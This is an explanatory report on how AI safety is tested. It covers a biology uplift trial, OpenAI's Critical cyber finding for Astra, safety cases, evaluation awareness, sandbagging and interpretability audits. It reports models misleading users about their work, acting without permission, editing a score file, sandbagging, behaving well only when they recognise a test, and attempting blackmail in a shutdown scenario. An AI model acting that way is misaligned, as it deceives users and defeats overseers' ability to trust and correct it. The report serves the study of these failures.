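The most direct way to test a threshold about novices is to give a model to some of them and not to others, then compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

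Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

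The other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

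The trial was too small to answer its main question because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The task was easier than a real attempt in that the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But it was also harder, because the participants weren't skilled at using the models. For example, 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong.

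Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests when the trial began, so the trial is good evidence that such scores can overstate how much models help novices in practice. It is much weaker evidence about current models, or about what a more skilled user could do.

Trials like this also take too long to guide a release. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and rated it High for biological risk while this trial was still running. GPT-5 came out in August, before the last session, and the researchers published their results six months after the trial ended. A developer that waited for such evidence would delay every model by most of a year. Trials are more useful for checking the proxies. If repeated trials show that models with a certain score on a written test give people little practical help, testers can set the threshold for that test with more confidence.

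### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra took just under four weeks from the first public warning to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model still under development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. It immediately began to tighten controls on network access and the model's weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

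As of 18 August, OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" be Critical. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that work on Astra already required the company's strictest security, and that a significant number of training and testing jobs remained paused until they could meet that standard. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra's results and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covered.

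OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. OpenAI ran at least some of these tests on a model with fewer cyber restrictions than the public one, as good elicitation requires.

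This is strong evidence of exceptional ability, but it doesn't match OpenAI's definition exactly. The Critical level refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and to all levels of severity. The published examples involve a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, so OpenAI must have judged that the same skill would carry over to other targets. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works without a person "guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. Both choices were cautious because they made a Critical finding easier to reach. A company that wanted to avoid that finding could have used the same gaps to argue that its model was only High.

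Although Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

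### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

Anthropic had applied a similar standard to biology more than a year earlier. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It didn't claim that the model had reached the threshold. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to add the stricter safeguards unless a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI later found that Astra had reached the company's threshold, but it had already imposed its strictest security while it was still uncertain.

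This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. When evidence is weak, who bears that burden can decide the outcome. Suppose a rule applied to models that at least double a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task, and the biology trial were the only evidence. The trial's best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, but the range extended to 2.62. The rule would not apply if the regulator had to prove a doubling, but it would apply if the developer had to rule one out.

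No finite set of tests can rule out an ability completely. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a type of task, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, and an attacker who succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. "Rule out" therefore means little until someone specifies a success rate and a level of confidence. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real task and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

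There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the training records and the specialists, and it gains most from the release. Outsiders who had to prove danger would depend on the developer for access. The main objection is that false alarms do harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. As models improve, developers may also become unable to rule out serious abilities in any new model, and the standard would then no longer distinguish between models.

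The burden of proof should therefore depend on the consequences of the finding. Being unable to rule out that a model has reached the threshold is enough to justify better security, closer monitoring and further tests, because a mistake would waste some money and time. It is too weak a basis for a permanent ban, since a developer might never be able to prove that the model is below the threshold. To release a model, the developer should have to show either that it is well below the threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

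This arrangement gives developers a reason to run weak tests, because low scores make a model look further from the threshold. A regulator can remove much of this incentive by setting minimum test conditions, such as using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a token budget suited to the relevant attacker and a stated number of attempts. A developer whose tests fell short of those conditions would not have shown that its model is below the threshold.

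## What can tests prove about a model's safety?

Testers can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. GPT-6 Astra found and used two software flaws that nobody had reported, which proved that it had that ability. If it had found none, the cause might have been a lack of ability, a small token budget, a poor prompt or a refusal to help. Successes also need checking, because a model may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks, or memorised the answer. Testers can usually find out by studying the successful attempt. They learn much less from a failed attempt about what the model would do with better tools or on its hundredth try.

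Tests for bad behaviour have the same limit. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had misled users in tests about what it had done and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests proved that these faults existed, but a clean result would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught these failures.

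### Safety cases

A developer that wants to claim its model is safe therefore has to explain why its test results support the claim. It can do this in a safety case, which the 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such reports.

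A safety case consists of a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a model can't help anyone attack a hospital, and the evidence might be that it scored 4 per cent on a hacking exercise. The argument then has to explain why the exercise is no harder than a real attack and why nobody could get a better score out of the model. Test reports often omit this argument, although it is the source of most of the doubt.

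Writing down the argument for a model's safety exposes its weak steps, but it can also encourage wishful thinking. The LessWrong post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes the worry that people whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it instead of assessing the risk.

Developers can argue for safety in three main ways:

- The model is unable to cause the harm. The evidence comes from capability tests.
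- The model may be able to cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it. The evidence comes from attempts to defeat the safeguards.
- The model can be trusted not to cause the harm. The evidence has to concern the model's aims, or at least how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

Safeguards may have to stop a malicious user or the model itself. In the second case, researchers use what they call a control argument. They assume that the model is working against its developer and ask whether monitoring and restrictions would still work. This argument doesn't require proof of the model's goals, but it is valid only while the restrictions remain effective.

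OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine an argument from trust. In November 2026, it signed an agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
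- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims compensate for each other's weaknesses. An absence of observed attempts means little if monitors couldn't have noticed one, so that claim depends on the one about detection. Because a model might behave well only in tests, Apollo will also examine training data and records of internal use. Apollo could still find all four claims plausible and be wrong, but only if the model had produced misleading results in several different kinds of check.

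### One cyber claim, step by step

Suppose a company claims that a person without hacking skills who spends $10,000 on its model cannot use it to take over a typical company's network. AISI published a template for arguments of this kind in November 2024. The company would test its model on proxy tasks, as testers do for capability thresholds, and its argument might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How the step could fail |
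| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack has to go through certain stages | Records of past attacks; advice from security experts | A new method skips a stage |
| The practice network is no harder to attack than a real one | Experts' comparison of the two | Real companies are more careless than the experts assume |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | A version without refusals, good tools, 100 million tokens per attempt | Someone builds better tools after release |
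| The model can't complete the attack | No success in 60 attempts | The true success rate is low but not zero |
| A novice couldn't supply the missing steps | A trial with novices | The novice buys help from a criminal |

Sixty failures are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of almost 5 per cent. At the $85 or so per attempt that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker in the claim can afford 117 attempts. With a 5 per cent chance each time, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show that the chance of any success in 117 attempts is below 5 per cent, the company would need about 6,800 failed attempts in a row, at a cost of roughly $580,000. A frontier developer can afford that, but the extra attempts strengthen only one row of the table, and the company could still be wrong about whether the practice network resembles a real one.

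Suppose the model then completes the attack once. The company can no longer argue that the model is incapable of it, but might claim instead that its safeguards prevent users of its website from getting this help. The tests now have to measure those safeguards. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, someone who made 20 independent tries would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. If a separate filter caught 99 per cent of what got through, it would take about 800 tries to have an even chance of beating both layers, and the company might well close the account before then. The layers may not be independent, though. A disguised request that gets past the model could also get past the filter, so testers should attack the complete system instead of multiplying the scores of its parts.

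### Why arguments from inability have weakened

In August 2024, AISI wrote that models at the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore enough. This position was convenient for developers, because a model that fails a biology test is unlikely to help someone make a weapon, whatever its aims or safeguards.

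The argument became weaker as models' scores rose. In Transformer's January 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would fail within the next year. The article cites LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts.

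Shlegeris was largely right about biology, where Anthropic four months later gave up the argument for Claude Opus 4. The change came later for the most serious cyber abilities, in August 2026, when OpenAI warned that Astra might be at the company's Critical level.

A high score on a quiz removes a reason for thinking that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. A developer can sometimes replace that reason with evidence from a more direct test. For example, a larger version of the Massachusetts laboratory trial could support a claim that a model gives novices little practical help, though the results would rarely arrive in time for the model's release.

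Arguments from inability are still useful for weaker models, and they help a regulator who has hundreds of these models to sort. If a small model fails easy tasks by a wide margin, even after fine-tuning and with a generous budget, officials have little reason to demand a full account of its safeguards. They need the other two kinds of argument for the few models near or above a capability threshold.

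### How many clean trials are enough?

A fault can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes this problem in the LessWrong post, and it affects arguments from both safeguards and trust.

The formula for the highest success rate still possible after *n* failed attempts, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), also gives the highest failure rate still possible after *n* independent trials without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence. For large *n*, that rate, *p*, is approximately:

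*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Running 3,000 trials without a failure therefore supports a claim that the model fails at most once in 1,000 cases. To claim at most one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day could fail 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if a failure means a rude reply, but not if it means working instructions for a nerve agent. Three million trials are affordable for short questions, but would cost $255 million for long attack attempts at $85 each.

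Repeating the same questions also makes a test look larger than it is. If a developer asks 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, it runs three million trials but tests only 1,000 different situations. When certain kinds of question trigger the fault, the bound should be based on a number closer to 1,000, which makes it about 0.3 per cent rather than one in a million.

Tests must also resemble actual use to show how often a model will fail. If 1 per cent of real tasks run for several days and the test set contains none of them, even three million trials without a failure place no limit on the failure rate in that 1 per cent. OpenAI's long-task model, for example, had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. A developer can reduce the mismatch by drawing test cases from records of real use, but a new product has no such records, and users will find new things to do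 with it.

Reports of failures in use don't show how often models fail either. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026, including models that hid mistakes from users. OpenAI said the cases shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often misbehaviour occurs. To estimate that rate, an outsider would need to know how many tasks the company monitored and how likely its monitors were to detect a problem.

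### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Manufacturers of aircraft parts can safely assume this of a bolt, but a language model may detect that a scenario looks artificial and act differently.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. The figure from one run can't be applied to 2026 models, but it shows that the rate can change a great deal during training. A developer therefore can't assume that a measurement taken partway through training still holds for the finished model.

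How much a recognition rate of 20.6 per cent would weaken the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises tests at random, about 2,380 of 3,000 clean trials would still be informative, and the bound would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.13 per cent. But if it recognises every test that offers it a chance to disable its monitoring, the developer would learn nothing about how it behaves when such a chance is real. The average recognition rate could be the same in both cases, so test reports should give the rate for each kind of scenario.

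Testers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Training can make this worse if an automated grader reads the reasoning and marks the model down for remarks about being tested, because the model may learn to leave out the remarks while still recognising tests. OpenAI now advises developers to hide written reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

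Recognition also matters for capability tests. Researchers have found that some models can deliberately do badly on these tests, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developer could not rule out either a dangerous ability or the ability to sandbag. A low score for such a model supports the argument that it lacks the dangerous ability only if the developer has a separate reason to think the model was trying.

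Testers can look for several signs of sandbagging. The model may fail easy tasks but solve harder ones of the same kind, its score may jump after a little fine-tuning, or its reasoning may mention failing on purpose. Each sign is uncertain, because models that aren't sandbagging also have uneven abilities, fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one, and a careful model might not write down its plan. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed sandbagging as a research category, for which the company was still working out the threats and the tests. A regulator should therefore treat a check that finds no sandbagging as modest evidence that a low score is accurate, and give it more weight when the testers had the model's raw reasoning and were allowed to fine-tune the model.

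### What laws ask for and what testers can show

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe, but that testers mostly see only what a model writes and does. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce this evidence and the access independent testers have.

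They argue that a model that hides an aim during a test produces the same record as a model that never had the aim, so testers can't use the record to tell them apart. Better tests catch more of the models that hide their aims badly, but they don't remove the problem. Seth and Sankarapu's table of claim types follows from this reasoning. In the table, "internal evidence" means evidence from the model's internal computations, such as probe results.

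| Type of claim | Evidence from behaviour | Internal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Sufficient | Not needed |
| An ability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

In the first two rows, Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate consequences, and that safety cases built on such tests are legitimate. Their best example is Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that measures specified properties such as bias and robustness.

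The table has no row for claims that a model lacks an ability, though most capability thresholds depend on such claims. Elsewhere, the paper lists narrow limits on ability among the claims that behavioural tests can support, and limits on catastrophic ability among those they can't. This distinction is hard to apply because a claim can fit both categories. The cyber claim about the novice with $10,000 is narrowly worded, but the ability it concerns could be catastrophic. It makes more sense to ask whether the model could be sandbagging. Thorough testing can support a claim of inability, with a stated margin of error, if the model couldn't be. Otherwise, the claim has the same weakness as a claim about hidden aims.

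Tests can be useful even when they are insufficient to prove a model safe. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a thorough test programme would detect such an aim half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the model could always hide its aim, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The value of the test therefore depends on how well a model can hide its aim, which testers can study by training models to hide something and seeing whether colleagues find it.

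Seth and Sankarapu support their claim about the law by reviewing 21 instruments, including statutes, voluntary codes and company frameworks. They rate an instrument green if independent testers can routinely check what it calls for, amber if testers can check it partly or with special access, and red if testers would need access that isn't in general use. Sixteen instruments are amber, three are red, AI Verify is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no rating.

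These ratings are much less persuasive than the argument about claim types. The paper rates the EU's rules for models with systemic risk amber and California's SB 53 red, although both have the same code (behavioural tests and documents) for the access that their accepted evidence assumes. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have rated SB 53 on whether anyone could verify that a model has no hidden objectives, but by that standard the EU rules would be red too. The paper also rates a strategy document from the United Arab Emirates amber although it has no access code, and refers to four red rows when its inventory has three.

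Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect their own judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. They tested the overall finding by changing five disputed ratings, and concluded that it would hold. But they didn't test the more doubtful step, which is reading a demand for proof into laws that may not contain one. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risk, along with notice of serious incidents. They infer that such a report has to assume the model has no hidden objectives. But a developer can comply by describing its assessment honestly, including what it couldn't establish.

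The paper's advice to legislators would still be sound if its ratings were wrong. A law should separate claims about measurable limits from claims that something hidden is absent, and require different evidence for each. Seth and Sankarapu would add internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside organisations already run. If that evidence proves unreliable, they would narrow the claims that governments ask developers to support. That seems right, because requiring proof that nobody can give encourages companies to write reports that overstate their evidence.

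### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Many discussions of safety cases concern the release of a finished model. For instance, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Hugging Face break-in had made it hard to argue that the danger begins at release.

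OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now it offers guidelines. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents have to cover three layers of protection:

- Alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developer intends. Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn high scores by cheating.
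- Containment, which keeps the model inside an isolated computer environment. Red teams keep trying to break out of it, and the company stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring, which should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Once the documents are ready, another member of the team checks the argument for weaknesses and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The company also has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

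The dissent is a sensible answer to the worry about wishful thinking, and the automatic pause works even if the argument for safety turns out to be wrong. But everyone who can veto a run works for the company that wants to finish it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes giving the board and members of the technical staff a veto too. He also objects that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This makes statistical sense, because if safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, counting them all gives a company 100 times as much evidence about the model as counting only those that succeed.

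The guidelines leave several decisions open. They recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking a run above certain levels, but The Indian Express reports no figure for those levels, and a limit of 1 per cent would be much stricter than one of 30 per cent. The accounts of the guidelines also describe who approves a run but give no maximum acceptable risk, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same case without either breaking a rule. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's release or its use inside the company.

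OpenAI has since addressed part of the last omission. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and relies heavily on security and isolation instead. OpenAI therefore argues that training is safe mainly because its safeguards hold. This is the more cautious argument, because outsiders can test a safeguard by attacking it. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape, but their failures show only that those models couldn't escape with the methods they tried.

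In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed something similar for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal doesn't settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

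OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to mistake for a measure of good behaviour. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous through reasoning training without its perplexity crossing the limit, and only the other evaluations would show that the developer had to produce a safety case. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

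## What can a model's internal workings confirm?

Researchers can read a model's internal computations well enough to find some of the aims other researchers have planted in it. They can't yet confirm that a model has no hidden aim, which is the kind of claim Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence for. For now, these methods are more useful for giving investigators leads and for checking whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

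### Four ways to look inside

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone with the weights can record the activations, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It scores one property that the researchers chose in advance, such as whether a response is deceptive.

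A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require that choice, is a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most strongly. A verifier then gets a list of the concepts active at each point in a response, although the list may be long and some of the names may be wrong.

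Activation patching tests whether part of a model's activations affects its output, by replacing that part and checking whether the output changes. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Claude would still have answered 8 if the spider pattern had been only a by-product.

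Researchers can also compare a model before and after a stage of training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a model, one with post-training and one without. They gave both a message from someone whose pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. As the models processed the message, the post-trained version's activations corresponded to words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the other version's corresponded to "pain" and "feels". Such comparisons can show what a stage of training added, but only if the developer has kept the earlier version.

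### A linear probe, step by step

Suppose a verifier wants a probe that detects deception.

1. The verifier collects 4,000 responses, half honest and half deceptive, and labels each one.
2. The verifier runs the responses through the model and records the activations at one layer.
3. An algorithm trains the probe on half of the responses. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results: score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*. Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until deceptive responses tend to score higher than honest ones.
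4. The verifier scores the other 2,000 responses, which played no part in training.
5. The verifier picks a threshold above which a response counts as suspicious. If 10 of the 1,000 honest responses score above it, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent. The share of deceptive responses above it is the detection rate.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance across all thresholds with a number called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

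Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported some of the best results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text, then tested them on harder scenarios, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B plays a trading bot and may hide insider trading from its boss. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses at a threshold that gave a 1 per cent false-positive rate on ordinary chat.

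A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most cases at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-positive rate, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' records. The test shows that one model's activations can help identify falsification in another model's text, but it provides little evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

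### What an alarm is worth

A probe can do well in a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses:

- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

True alarms make up 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent of all alarms, or fewer than 1 in 100. At the 18.9 per cent detection rate in *AgentDecept*, about 1 in 530 alarms would be true.

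For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. By the 3/*n* rule, the verifier would need about 31,500 honest responses without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low. Counting alarms wouldn't reveal the deception either. The probe would flag 1 per cent of a completely honest model's responses and 1.0094 per cent of this model's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with a million responses.

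The same probe is much more useful in a test designed to tempt the model to deceive. If 1 response in 10 is deceptive, the probe flags 95 deceptive responses and 9 honest ones in every 1,000, so 91 per cent of its alarms are correct. A verifier should therefore use probes mainly to choose which transcripts to study in an audit. In everyday monitoring, an alarm can justify a second check but is far too weak to justify an accusation.

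### Can auditors find a planted aim?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose the model. The fourth team could only chat with it. The result is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability.

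Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

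With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered success by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

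Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but several other tools raised them to 14 or 15. Another internal tool, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

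A stronger investigator might make better use of internal evidence, since Haiku 4.5 often had relevant clues but failed to draw the right conclusion. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. A verifier with a limited budget should probably try varied prompting first.

### Reading words from activations

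Gurnee and colleagues introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's current activations would make it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they compute:

*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The derivative measures how much a small change at this layer alters the model's final activations. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the model's general behavior more than its response to any one text. A verifier multiplies the current activations by *J* and applies the model's usual output step to get a ranked list of words.

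In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "scenario". With those patterns removed, Sonnet wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

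This suggests that part of Sonnet's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but it doesn't establish how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real office. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, points out in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that the lens finds concepts only approximately. He adds that errors probably matter more when researchers alter activations than when they just read them.

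Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective from the blind auditing test. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared in a version without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list dominated by ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

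A second planted flaw shows how comparing versions of a model can help. Researchers trained a model on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on coding, and finally safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the original model's activations. They appeared after the training on documents, became more common after reinforcement learning, and were less common, but still present, after safety training. A regulator could use such a comparison to check whether safety training had removed a problem or only made it harder to see in conversation.

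Anthropic has used the lens to audit models before release. In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. An auditor could already see the false values in the log, but the lens added evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake.

Nanda's team reproduced the central findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing Gemini, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and thinks it will produce many false positives and miss some important things. Anthropic invited his review, but his team works for a competitor.

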